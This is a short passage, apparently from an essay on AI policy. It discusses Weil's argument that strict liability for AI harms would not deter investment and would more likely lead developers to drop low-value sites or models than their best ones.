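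Weil argues that fears that liability will stifle innovation are overstated, because if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, companies will still invest heavily even if they have to pay for the harm it causes. By the same reasoning, strict liability would rarely lead a top developer to give up its best model, unless the expected harm was far greater than in the invented case. It would be more likely to lead the developer to close a site it hardly needed or delete a model that earned almost nothing.
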